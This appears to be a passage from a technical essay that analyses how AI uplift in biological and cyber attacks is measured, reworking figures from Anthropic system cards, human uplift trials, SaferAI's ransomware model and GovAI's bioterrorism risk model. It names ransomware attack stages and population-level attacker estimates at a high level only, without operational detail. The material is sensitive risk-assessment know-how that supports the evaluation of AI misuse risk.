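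Anthropic published the average scores in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on the models' safety testing. The table adds the absolute gain, and the odds ratio that would result if the scores were probabilities.

| Group | Average score | Absolute gain | Ratio of scores (Anthropic's figure) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | +17 points | 1.70 | 2.2 |
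| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | +38 points | 2.53 | 5.1 |

Anthropic compared the ratios with thresholds from its own threat analysis. It judged that a total uplift of 5× or more, or an absolute gain of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable. Both models scored below 2.8×. Anthropic still considered Opus 4 too close to that threshold to rule out significant additional risk, and released it with the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, which it reserves for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training. The odds ratio for Opus 4 is above 5, so the same scores could have crossed the upper threshold under that measure.

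The upper threshold of 5× was also out of reach in this trial. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from every AI user would have produced a ratio of 4 and an absolute gain of 0.75. An uplift of 5× or an absolute gain of 0.8 is possible only if the comparison group scores 20% or less. The lower threshold, 2.8×, corresponded to an average score of 70% in the AI group.

Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8×, but the margin was small compared with the uncertainty. Anthropic gives the average scores as 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 25% ± 13% for the control group. If the ± figures are standard deviations among about nine people per group, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.75 to 3.6.

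The thresholds refer to total uplift across the whole pathway. Anthropic acknowledges that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, and says it used a similar threshold for plans to be cautious. This is cautious if planning accounts for the largest part of the total gain, but not if the model also helps at other stages. Five stage ratios of 1.38, each far below 2.8, would multiply to 5.

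Later system cards from Anthropic don't continue the series. The Claude Opus 4.5 card lists a virology uplift trial, and the Claude Opus 4.6 card lists a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial". For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, the available figures are counts of critical failures. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a third party's summary of that system card, participants in a virology trial made 4.3 critical failures on average with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

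### Why a ratio of scores is not a ratio of chances

In the 2025 trial, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, with or without AI. If a critical failure means the plan would not work, the observed success rate was zero in every group, so the ratio of success rates is undefined even though scores rose by a factor of 2.5.

A rubric awards points for each part that is right, so a plan can do well on most parts and still fail. Suppose that a plan has ten parts, all of them necessary, and that the score is the share of parts that are right. The average scores of 25% and 63% could then correspond to very different success rates:

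- If each part is right independently, with a probability equal to the average score, the chance that all ten are right is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%, with AI and 0.25¹⁰, or about 0.0001%, without it. The ratio is about 10,000.
- If everyone gets the same difficult part wrong, nobody succeeds in either group.
- If the ten parts turn out not to be necessary after all, and a rough plan is good enough, everyone succeeds in both groups and the ratio is 1.

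The score ratio also depends on how many easy points the rubric contains. If Deloitte had added 20 points for things everybody gets right to a 100-point rubric, the same plans would have averaged 45 and 83 out of 120, and the ratio would have fallen from 2.5 to 1.8. Anthropic's figures depend on the rubric too, since it had to regrade an earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an updated rubric, which put that model's uplift at 1.53×.

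Counts of critical failures are a better starting point, because a plan with none might work. But converting them into a chance of success requires another assumption, about how failures are distributed across plans. If failures occurred independently, an average of 6.6 would leave about 0.14% of plans with none, and an average of 4.3 would leave about 1.4%. Cutting the average by a third would then make a flawless plan ten times as likely. However, failures probably cluster in the plans of weaker participants, in which case flawless plans would be more common in both groups and the ratio could be quite different. Nobody produced a complete protocol, which is compatible with either assumption.

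Older trials have an additional problem because they used rating scales, on which the ratio between two averages depends on how the scale is numbered. Average ratings of 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 9 have a ratio of 1.25, but renumbering the scale from 0 to 8 turns them into 3 and 4, with a ratio of 1.33. The research organisation RAND used a nine-point scale for plans written with models available in the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which reports a later trial by Amazon researchers and others, summarises RAND's result: 15 teams took part, and the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). OpenAI's 2024 trial scored answers out of ten. The RAND and OpenAI trials were early attempts to find out whether models helped at all, and neither gives a ratio that can be used in the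 product.

### Test questions and expert judgments

Some trials report percentages that look more like probabilities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with programming experience mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

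Accuracy is the probability of answering a test question correctly, so a ratio of 4.16 compares probabilities, but of answering questions rather than passing stages. An attacker doesn't need to answer a random selection of the questions correctly, and a question about a minor detail counts as much as one about a step that decides the outcome. The ratio also can't apply to a stage that attackers pass more than 24% of the time without AI, because multiplying by 4.16 would give a probability above 100%.

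The written and laboratory trials used models of the same generation, and both included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The gain was about fourfold on written problems and about 1.4-fold on a typical laboratory task. The participants and problems differed, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much of the gain on written problems carries over to laboratory work, but it is a good reason not to use the fourfold figure for production.

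Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than novices using them. This contradicts the earlier assumption that a stage fails only if both the AI and the person fail, because under that assumption a person with AI would always do at least as well as the AI alone. People sometimes ignored good answers or failed to ask for them, so holding the failure ratio constant on the grounds that AI can do the task itself would overstate the gain.

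Gupta and colleagues come closest to asking experts for the numbers needed to multiply across stages. They recruited 527 people with limited technical training to write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. Some used a pre-release model from the start, some never used it, and some used it only to revise a plan they had written without it. Experts who didn't know which plans involved the model rated each stage for accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success, from 0 to 100%. They also estimated the chance that the whole plan would lead to a successful delivery.

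The researchers counted a gain as "material" if, on at least one measure, it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and at least 10% of the measure's range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met this standard. The developers then retrained the model and strengthened its content filter, and a repeat test found no material gain.

On a scale from 0 to 100%, a tenth of the range is ten percentage points. A stage whose estimated chance rises from 60% to 70% can therefore count, with a ratio of only 1.17, while one that rises from 5% to 14% can't, even though its ratio is 2.8. If four stages all rose from 5% to 14%, the pathway probability would be about 61 times as high, but none of the gains would count under the rule. A finding of no material uplift is therefore compatible with a large ratio for the whole pathway if the stages are hard.

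These percentages are also opinions about plans that nobody carried out, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Because the experts were asked for probabilities, it is legitimate to multiply their answers, but the answers may still be wrong. Since the same experts rated the stages and the whole plan, researchers could check the estimates by multiplying those for the stages and comparing the result with the overall estimate. A large disagreement would mean that the experts were not giving conditional probabilities, or had different ideas of what the stages include.

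Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* raises the concern that existing evaluations may miss important physical bottlenecks. Most of the numbers concern planning, partly because it is the easiest stage to test safely.

### How many people a modest gain requires

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was the largest of its kind, and it was still too small to detect a modest gain at a hard task. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

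n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p′ − p)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the success rate is 5% at baseline and 7% with AI, the terms in square brackets are 0.0475 and 0.0651, and the squared difference is 0.0004. The trial would then need about 2,200 people per group, or 4,400 altogether.

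| Baseline | People per group to detect a ratio of 1.2 | People per group to detect a ratio of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,200 | 2,200 |
| 10% | 3,800 | 1,030 |
| 20% | 1,700 | 440 |
| 50% | 380 | 90 |

A trial with 75 people per group is almost large enough to detect a 1.4-fold increase in the success rate at an easy task, but detecting the same increase at a task with a 5% baseline would take about 30 times as many people. Small trials therefore provide the least information about the hard stages, where there is the most room for improvement. A finding of "no significant difference" at such a stage means only that the gain was probably not enormous.

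Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a large difference in completing all three core tasks, not a ratio of 1.4 at single tasks. They relied on gains compounding across the tasks. Based on a pilot, they assumed that AI would raise the chance of success from 53% to 58% at core task 1, from 58.5% to 85.5% at core task 2 and from 42% to 63% at core task 3. Those ratios (1.09, 1.46 and 1.5) multiply to 2.4. After allowing for the tendency of the same people to succeed at core tasks 1 and 3, they expected completion to rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15. About 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

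The actual completion rate without AI was 6.6%, about a third of the assumed rate. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the observed baseline, the trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the completion rate. It had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would have raised it to about 17%.

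Hong and colleagues say their results probably rule out a ratio above 2.6 for a typical task, and suggest that this can inform policy discussions. The limit is useful for a single task but very loose for a pathway, because a ratio of 2.6 at each of four stages would multiply P by about 46, and a ratio of 1.19 at each stage would be enough to double it.

If gains compound, they are easier to detect over a whole sequence than at one stage. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of the three core tasks, and the ratios compounded fully, completion would rise from 6.6% to 18%, and about 125 people per group would be enough to detect the increase. In the four-stage example, where the baseline is only 0.4% and ratios of 1.4 would raise P to 1.5%, a trial would need about 1,200 people per group. That is still roughly half the number needed to tell 5% from 7% at a single stage. Researchers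 can't run such a trial for a real attack, but they could give volunteers a longer sequence of safe tasks and choose tasks that people without AI complete often enough to give a usable baseline.

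## How wrong baselines distort the result

The baseline that Hong and colleagues derived from a pilot was almost three times too high, and baselines for real attacks rest on weaker evidence. An error in a baseline can leave the pathway ratio unchanged or inflate it a hundredfold, depending on which inputs the analyst estimated separately.

### When the error cancels

The pathway ratio is the product of the stage ratios, so it contains no baseline. The absolute gain does:

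P′ − P = P × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ − 1).

If the stage ratios are right and the baselines are wrong, the pathway ratio is still right, but the absolute gain is wrong by the same factor as P, the baseline chance of completing the whole pathway.

Suppose an analyst gives each of five stages a baseline of 0.4 when the true value for each is 0.2, and AI multiplies each by 1.2. The pathway ratio is 2.49 with either set of baselines. Without AI, P is 0.01024 with the analyst's baselines and 0.00032 with the true ones, a 32-fold difference (2⁵). The analyst would predict 1,524 extra successes per 100,000 attempts, when the true number would be 48. The analyst's estimate of expected harm per year would also be 32 times too high.

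Errors in different directions partly offset each other. If each of the five baselines is wrong by a factor of two, and the direction is random each time, the overall chance of success is off by a factor of two 62% of the time, by a factor of eight 31% of the time, and by a factor of 32 6% of the time. But errors in expert estimates are probably in the same direction, because a single belief, such as that hands-on work is very hard, affects the estimate for every stage that involves such work.

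The cancellation also requires each ratio to be the same at the true baseline as at the assumed one. The ratio will differ if AI multiplies the odds of success instead of the probability.

### When the ratio is the unstable number

The situation reverses when an analyst directly estimates the success rate with AI. Suppose that rate is 10% and the baseline is uncertain.

| Baseline | Success with AI | Probability ratio | Absolute gain |
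|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 9 points |
| 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 9.9 points |

As the baseline shrinks, the ratio can grow without limit, but the absolute gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. If this is one stage of a pathway, the ratio for the whole attack also ranges from 2 to 100 depending on the baseline, even though the number of successful attacks with AI is the same in all three rows.

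Small trials often leave the baseline uncertain. If none of 30 people in a comparison group succeeds, the true baseline could be zero or several percent. A true rate of 0.1% would produce no successes 97% of the time, a rate of 1% would do so 74% of the time, and a rate of 5% would do so 21% of the time. The usual upper limit on the baseline is the rate that would produce no successes only 5% of the time, which is 9.5% for a group of 30. Statisticians approximate this limit as 3 divided by the number of people, which gives 10%.

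If 3 of 30 AI users succeed in the same trial, the AI rate is 10%. Dividing that by the highest plausible baseline gives a minimum ratio of about 1, and the data don't set a maximum. Even this minimum is too high, because it ignores chance in the AI group. If AI made no difference and three of the 60 participants succeeded, all three would be in the AI group about 12% of the time.

When the comparison group has no successes, some analysts add half a success and half a failure to each group so that the ratio can be calculated. That gives (3.5/31)/(0.5/31) = 7. Adding a tenth instead of a half gives 31. The ratio depends almost entirely on the size of the correction, so it should not go into a product. It is better to report the lower limit, or to calculate P′ directly from the success rate with AI. To show that a baseline is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 people in the comparison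 group with no successes, or about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Multiplying a baseline also gives zero for attacks that nobody currently attempts, however much AI helps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant, where the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts would both be zero. The paper treats such attacks as a separate problem from estimating relative change in an existing kind of attack.

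### SaferAI's baselines and uplifted values

SaferAI's models show how both cases arise in practice. Murray and colleagues first set the baseline using historical rates, incident reports and expert review. They then link each uncertain step to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems. For a given task in the benchmark, they ask experts how likely an attacker would be to pass the step with an AI that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder.

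Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. A computer fits a beta distribution (a curve confined to the range from 0 to 1) to each answer about a probability, and the Monte Carlo simulation draws values from these curves.

This takes a lot of expert time. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part covered one of the nine attack scenarios. For all nine scenarios, the modellers also used simulated experts, which they created by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different profiles.

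The scenario with human estimates was a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. The table shows the most likely values for each step, and the simulated experts supplied the figures for AI. "Late-2025 AI" means the best systems available when the modellers ran the simulation, and "stronger AI" means a system that solves every task in the benchmarks.

| Step | Baseline (90% range) | With late-2025 AI | With stronger AI |
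|---|---|---|---|
| Two preparatory steps | 100% each | 100% each | 100% each |
| Entering the network | 60% (25–90%) | 66% | 77% |
| Running code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining privileges | 70% (25–90%) | 76% | 82% |
| Exploring the network | 85% (70–95%) | 81% | 81% |
| Moving between machines | 65% (50–80%) | 70% | 71% |
| Collecting data | 90% (75–95%) | 90% | 90% |
| Keeping remote control | 90% (80–100%) | 93% | 93% |
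| Copying data out | 85% (70–90%) | 91% | 91% |
| Disrupting the target | 80% (60–90%) | 82% | 84% |
| Product | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |

The modellers calculated the 6.4%, and the other two products follow from their unrounded figures. They estimate a 30% chance that the victim pays, but they count this as part of the harm and leave it out of the product.

The pathway ratio for late-2025 AI is 11.0/6.4 = 1.71, but part of that increase does not come from AI. The modellers did not ask for uplift estimates at the four steps with a baseline of 85% or more (exploring, collecting, remote control and copying data out). The values for these steps still changed between the two columns, presumably because fitting curves to the baseline ranges moves the most likely value a little. Together, these changes add 5% to the product. The five steps with uplift estimates give a ratio of 1.63. At the running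 code step, the stronger AI has a slightly lower value than the weaker one, and the modellers acknowledge that the simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder benchmark task.

Because the table sets the preparatory steps at 100%, it can't show any gain from AI there. If attackers in fact passed one of those steps only 80% of the time without AI, and AI made success certain, the table would miss a 1.25-fold gain unless the experts had added it somewhere else.

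The baseline for running code is the least certain. If it were 20%, the low end of its range, the baseline chance that an attempt succeeds (P) would be 2.6% instead of 6.4%. The modellers multiply P by 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year and $0.8 million per success, so baseline harm would fall from $102 million a year to $41 million. The effect on the pathway ratio depends on whether the experts would change their estimate for the step with AI. If they kept it at 61%, the ratio would rise from 1.7 to 4.3. If they lowered it in proportion to the baseline, the ratio would stay at 1.7. The experts estimate the probability with AI directly, but they see the baseline when they do, so their answers would probably fall between these two cases.

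The modellers suspect that at least one expert in the human study ignored the baseline, because that expert's AI-assisted value was a third of the baseline for the same quantity. Taken literally, that answer would cut the total risk by a factor of three.

Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad baselines. They sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, and a reviewer is more likely to spot a number that contradicts common knowledge than one that is wrong by a factor of 1.5. Five errors of that size in the same direction would change P by a factor of 7.6.

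The product can also be checked against outside evidence. With 200 attempts a year, a 6.4% chance of success and an average ransom of $165,000, each ten-person group would take in about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per person before costs. The modellers scale this up to all ransomware groups and get roughly $600 million, against a reported global total of $813 million in 2024, so the model isn't wildly wrong overall. The check can't confirm the stage baselines, though, because an attempt count that is too high would offset a P that is too low. No such check exists for kinds of attack that have almost never succeeded.

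The data behind the baselines are thin even for computer crime. Estimating the chance of success requires data on failed attacks as well as successful ones, but criminals reveal little, mostly about attacks that worked, and victims can report only the attacks they detect.

### How uncertainty spreads through the product

If a baseline is a range instead of a single value, P is also a range. The range of P is easiest to calculate if the uncertainty about each stage probability is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, and the sum of independent quantities that each follow a bell curve also follows a bell curve.

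Suppose that the 90% interval for a stage spans a factor of ten, for example from 3% to 30%. On a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln 10 / (2 × 1.645) = 0.70.

Variances add, so for five such stages the standard deviation for P is 0.70 × √5 = 1.565. The 90% interval for P then spans a factor of 10^√5, or about 170. If the middle estimate for each stage is 10%, the middle estimate for P is 1 in 100,000, and the interval runs from about 1 in 1.3 million to 1 in 7,600.

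The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times its median, or 3.4 times here, and expected harm depends on the mean. An analyst who asks experts for median values and multiplies the five answers gets the median of P. The expected harm would be 3.4 times what that product implies. Multiplying the five means would give the right answer if the errors are independent.

Most of the expected harm comes from unlikely cases in which several stages are easier than people think. With these figures, the top tenth of the distribution accounts for about 61% of the mean. A simulation that misestimates the extremes will therefore get the mean wrong even if its middle values are good. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method. Their experts give ranges around an average rather than for extreme outcomes, so the method probably underestimates total risk where rare disasters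 dominate.

If the errors are not independent, the spread is much larger. If the estimates for all five stages were too high together or too low together, the range would be 10⁵-fold instead of 170-fold. SaferAI's baselines for the ransomware scenario show the same contrast. Setting every step to the low end of its range gives P = 0.11%, and setting every step to the high end gives 43%, nearly a 390-fold difference. If the errors are independent, the lognormal approximation gives a 90% range of only about 12-fold. Three steps (entering the network, running code and gaining privileges) account for about 90% of the variance in that case, so better data on the other six would hardly narrow the range.

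The most likely values in the table are also the wrong inputs for calculating a mean. For gaining privileges, the most likely value is 70%, but a beta distribution that fits the range of 25% to 90% almost exactly has a mean of 60%. The modellers call combining most likely values directly "statistically unsound" and use the simulation for their published risk estimates. Their 6.4% is a simple product for checking the model.

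A well-known example of this problem comes from astronomy. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines the Drake equation, which multiplies a series of factors to estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy we might detect. Using a single plausible value for each factor often gives a large number, which makes it seem strange that we have detected none.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints, 0.1 each, gives one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that predicts 100 civilisations and a chance of about 4 in 10⁴⁴ that the galaxy is empty. When a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The average is 100 civilisations in both calculations, but in the second, most of it comes from a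 minority of very crowded galaxies. Using ranges based on the scientific literature, the paper reports a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

An analyst of attacks usually wants the mean of P, which the simple product of means gives. But a decision-maker who sees only the mean won't know that P is probably well below it. In the five-stage example, the true P has a 78% chance of being lower than the mean.

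GovAI estimates the yearly risk of one type of bioterrorism attack at 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.40%), and at 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) if future AI crosses certain thresholds. The intervals span 70-fold and 85-fold, and they overlap a good deal. Four of the six parameters are the same in both estimates, so an error in one of them raises or lowers both figures together. The sevenfold ratio between the figures is therefore less uncertain than either figure alone, and the overlap is not evidence that AI might make no difference.

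### Does a 10% error in each step matter?

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025), which proposes a way to score the danger of AI-written instructions, makes a much more optimistic claim about errors. It states that a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities produces an error of only about 1% in the final score. If this held for errors in general, wrong baselines would hardly matter.

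The claim rests on replacing many different step probabilities with one common value. Suppose that there are n steps, that p is their average, and that step i has probability p + αᵢ. Kim and Potluri expand the logarithm of the product:

ln P ≈ n ln p + (1/p) Σαᵢ − (1/2p²) Σαᵢ².

Because p is the average, the deviations αᵢ sum to zero and the middle term disappears. Only the squared term is left, and squaring a deviation of 10% gives 1%.

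The result concerns how the steps vary around an average that the analyst already knows. Suppose a procedure has 14 steps, half of them 10% above the average p and half 10% below. Each pair multiplies to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times p², and seven pairs give about 0.93 times p¹⁴. Using the average for every step is therefore off by about 7%. The formula gives the same answer, since Σαᵢ²/2p² is 14 × 0.01/2 = 0.07. The 1% figure applies only if 10% is the size of all the deviations combined, in which case each step differs from the average by less than 3%. Even a 7% error is small compared with the other uncertainties, so using the average is reasonable.

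Errors in the average don't cancel. If each of the 14 step probabilities is 10% too high, P is too high by a factor of 1.1¹⁴ = 3.8, and if each is 10% too low, P is too low by a factor of 4.4. If the errors are instead independent with a standard deviation of 10%, P is usually within a factor of about 1.9 of the truth. The derivation doesn't limit the error in the average, so any limit has to come from data. Kim and Potluri say that readers should treat the scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, which is closer to what the mathematics supports.

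The overall chance of success in a long sequence is sensitive to small errors in the step probabilities, even if every step is reliable. If a surgical team gets each of 14 independent steps right 97% of the time, the whole operation goes right 65% of the time (0.97¹⁴). At 99% per step it goes right 87% of the time, and at 95% only 49%. Most trials can't detect a difference of two percentage points in a step probability.

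Multiplying the average step rates to get 65% also assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent. The share of operations that go right from start to finish could be as low as 58%, if no operation has more than one mistake, or as high as 97%, if the mistakes all fall on the same difficult operations. Real mistakes probably cluster, so 65%, which is close to the bottom of that range, is likely to be too low.

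### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, argues that this kind of underestimate is systematic. In an essay on what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", he claims that people can make almost any outcome look improbable by listing enough stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities.

His best-known example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver from August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance. The product is 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the 50% for the later stages is hard to defend, because a candidate who had got through the first four would by then be the favourite.

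Yudkowsky gives three reasons for the bias, and all three apply to attack pathways.

People estimate the chance of success at a late stage for a typical attacker, not for one who has already succeeded at every earlier stage. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, multiplying the ordinary success rates for each stage gave less than a fifth of the completion rate without AI.

**People avoid extreme probabilities.** Someone who is almost sure that a step will succeed may still write 90%. If the true chance is 99% at each of ten steps, writing 90% for each lowers the estimated overall chance of success from about 90% to 35%.

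**People leave out alternative routes.** Each stage on the list describes one way of getting through, and a real attacker might have others. Murray and colleagues discuss the standard remedy, a "leak" term for routes the model does not include, but set it to zero for simplicity.

Anterola and colleagues' product for a network attack differs sevenfold from the completion rate in a similar test. This gap points to the same conclusion, though differences between the two tasks may explain some of it.

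Multiplying the stage probabilities gives an exact result, whatever the number of stages, if each conditional probability is correct. An attack that requires seven difficult steps is improbable. To refute an estimate as a multiple-stage fallacy, a critic has to show that a stage has the wrong probability or that a route is missing.

There is also evidence that judging the whole at once produces the opposite error. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between two bets. One paid out for drawing a red marble from a bag that was 50% red. The other paid out for drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance. Most people preferred the second bet. They seem to have judged the sequence by its individual draws, each of which had a 90% chance of success. An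 expert who gives a single probability for a completed attack could overestimate it for the same reason.

Neither bias makes one method better in general, so analysts benefit from asking the same experts for an overall estimate as well as one for each stage. If the experts put the overall chance of success at 5% but their stage estimates multiply to 0.5%, the analyst can ask which stage they would raise, or which route they had in mind that the listed stages leave out.

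The fallacy makes P too small, and it can also make uplift look too large. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of success, P is already about 90%, so AI can multiply it by at most 1.1. An analyst who gave each step 90% would calculate a maximum of 2.9, and might credit AI with a large gain that is impossible.

Leaving out a route exaggerates the ratio in the same way. Suppose an analyst models one route with a 0.004 chance of success and overlooks a second that is equally likely to succeed. If AI doubles the chance of success on the modelled route only, the analyst would report a ratio of 2 when the true ratio is about 1.5. The number of extra successes, about 4 per 1,000 attempts, is almost the same with or without the overlooked route.

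## A published calculation from a trial result to yearly risk

Luca Righetti's 2025 model for GovAI calculates deaths per year from a trial result. The yearly risks of 0.15% and 1.05% in the last section come from this model, which covers attacks by individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti used it to estimate how much that risk would rise if a trial showed that AI enables more people to complete the laboratory work.

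The hypothetical trial has 100 participants with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), who get three months, a budget of $100,000 and a cash incentive to succeed. One group has the best current AI systems. The other has the internet and AI systems of roughly 2023 quality, so the trial would measure the gain over 2023 systems rather than over the internet alone. GovAI sets its danger threshold at a gain of ten percentage points, and the scenario assumes success rises from 1% to 11%.

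With 50 people in each group, such a gain would reach the 5% significance level only about a third of the time, and there is a 61% chance that nobody in the comparison group succeeds. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, a rough 95% interval for the difference in completing all three core tasks runs from −9 to +6 percentage points. Its upper end is below the threshold, although those participants worked on separate tasks.

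### The six parameters

GovAI multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who would get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack causes at least 10,000 deaths, and the number of deaths if it does. GovAI models three groups separately: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with STEM degrees, and everyone else.

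The same numbers fit the formula used so far, in which yearly harm is attempts × P × harm per success. Attempts is the number of people times the share who try, and P is the two success rates times the chance of an epidemic.

| Group | People | Attempts per year | Laboratory success | Success outside the laboratory | Chance of an epidemic | P | Yearly risk | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
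| Biology PhDs | 150,000 | 0.045 | 20% | 67% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.121% | 74% |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 0.6 | 1% | 26% | 20% | 0.052% | 0.031% | 19% |
| Others | 200 million | 2 | 0.1% | 26% | 20% | 0.0052% | 0.010% | 6% |
| All | | 2.6 | | | | | 0.162% | |

The total of 0.162% is close to the published 0.15%. An exact match is unlikely because the published totals come from a Monte Carlo simulation.

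Biology PhDs make fewer than 2% of the attempts, about one every 22 years, but account for about three-quarters of the risk. A PhD's attempt is about 500 times as likely to cause an epidemic as an attempt by someone in the "others" group. GovAI also lists its own estimates of each group's yearly chance of carrying out an attack, 0.35% for the PhDs and 0.1% and 0.05% for the other two groups, which would put the PhDs' share at 70%.

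The table also implies 2.6 attempts a year worldwide. One of the databases that GovAI consulted lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024, or about 0.4 a year. The model's rate is more than six times as high, though some attempts never become public and the model counts anyone who puts in at least a month of effort.

### What the operational figure means

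GovAI's paper gives conflicting definitions of its operational parameter, which covers success outside the laboratory. The main tables label the values as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", which would mean that 67% of PhDs fail and 33% succeed. But the section that derives the parameter describes it as a success rate and says that PhDs should have the higher one. Recomputing the totals shows which definition is correct.

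| Reading of the parameter | Capable people, baseline | Capable people, with AI | Risk, baseline | Risk, with AI | Ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (67%, 26%, 26%) | 124,000 | 1.13 million | 0.16% | 1.14% | 7.0 |
| Success rate (67%, 33%, 33%) | 152,000 | 1.43 million | 0.17% | 1.38% | 7.9 |
| Failure rate (67%, 26%, 26%) | 306,000 | 3.13 million | 0.18% | 2.66% | 15 |
| Published totals | 89,000 | 981,000 | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 |

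Reading the parameter as a failure rate gives a plausible baseline risk, but it overstates the number of capable people more than threefold and the risk with AI by a factor of two and a half. The parameter is therefore a success rate mislabeled as a failure rate.

There are two success-rate rows because the tables in GovAI disagree. For STEM graduates and others, the summary table gives 33%, the results tables give 26%, and the text gives 50%. The results tables fit the published totals best. The rebuilt number of capable people is still too high, partly because it uses 0.1% for laboratory success among "others", while one table gives 0.05%. Using 0.05% would lower the baseline count to 98,000.

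Within each table, the parameter is the same with and without AI, even though the scenario assumes that AI helps with operational planning as well as laboratory work. GovAI assumes that AI's help outside the laboratory and the selection effect described earlier roughly cancel, but nobody has measured either. If that help were larger and raised the parameter for the two less expert groups from 26% to 39%, the yearly risk with AI would be 1.58% instead of 1.14%.

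### Why elevenfold becomes sevenfold

In the published figures, AI multiplies the number of capable people by 11 but the yearly risk only by 7. The scenario changes these inputs:

- Laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% for PhDs, from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates and from 0.1% to 1% for others.
- The share of people who try doubles for STEM graduates and others, and stays the same for PhDs.

The risk ratio for the whole population is an average of the ratios for the groups, with each group weighted by its share of the baseline risk. If group g has baseline risk B_g and ratio R_g, the total risk with AI is the sum of B_g × R_g, and dividing by the total baseline risk gives

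R = Σ (share of baseline risk)_g × R_g.

| Group | Ratio for laboratory success | Ratio for attempts | Group ratio | Share of baseline risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.744 | 1.49 |
| STEM graduates | 11 | 2 | 22 | 0.192 | 4.23 |
| Others | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.064 | 1.28 |
| All | | | | 1 | 7.0 |

The increase in the number of capable people is also a weighted average of the groups' gains, but here each group's weight is its share of capable people at baseline. PhDs make up 16% of that baseline, so their twofold gain barely lowers the average, and the recalculated ratio is 9.1. The published ratio is 11 because its baseline count is lower. PhDs have a much larger weight in the risk ratio because they are 10 to 30 times as likely as the others to try.

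The fall from elevenfold to sevenfold would have been larger if AI had not also increased the number of attempts. Adding the changes one at a time shows how much each one affects the result.

| Changes included | Yearly risk | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success, 1% to 11% | 0.47% | 2.9 |
| Also PhDs' laboratory success, 20% to 40% | 0.59% | 3.7 |
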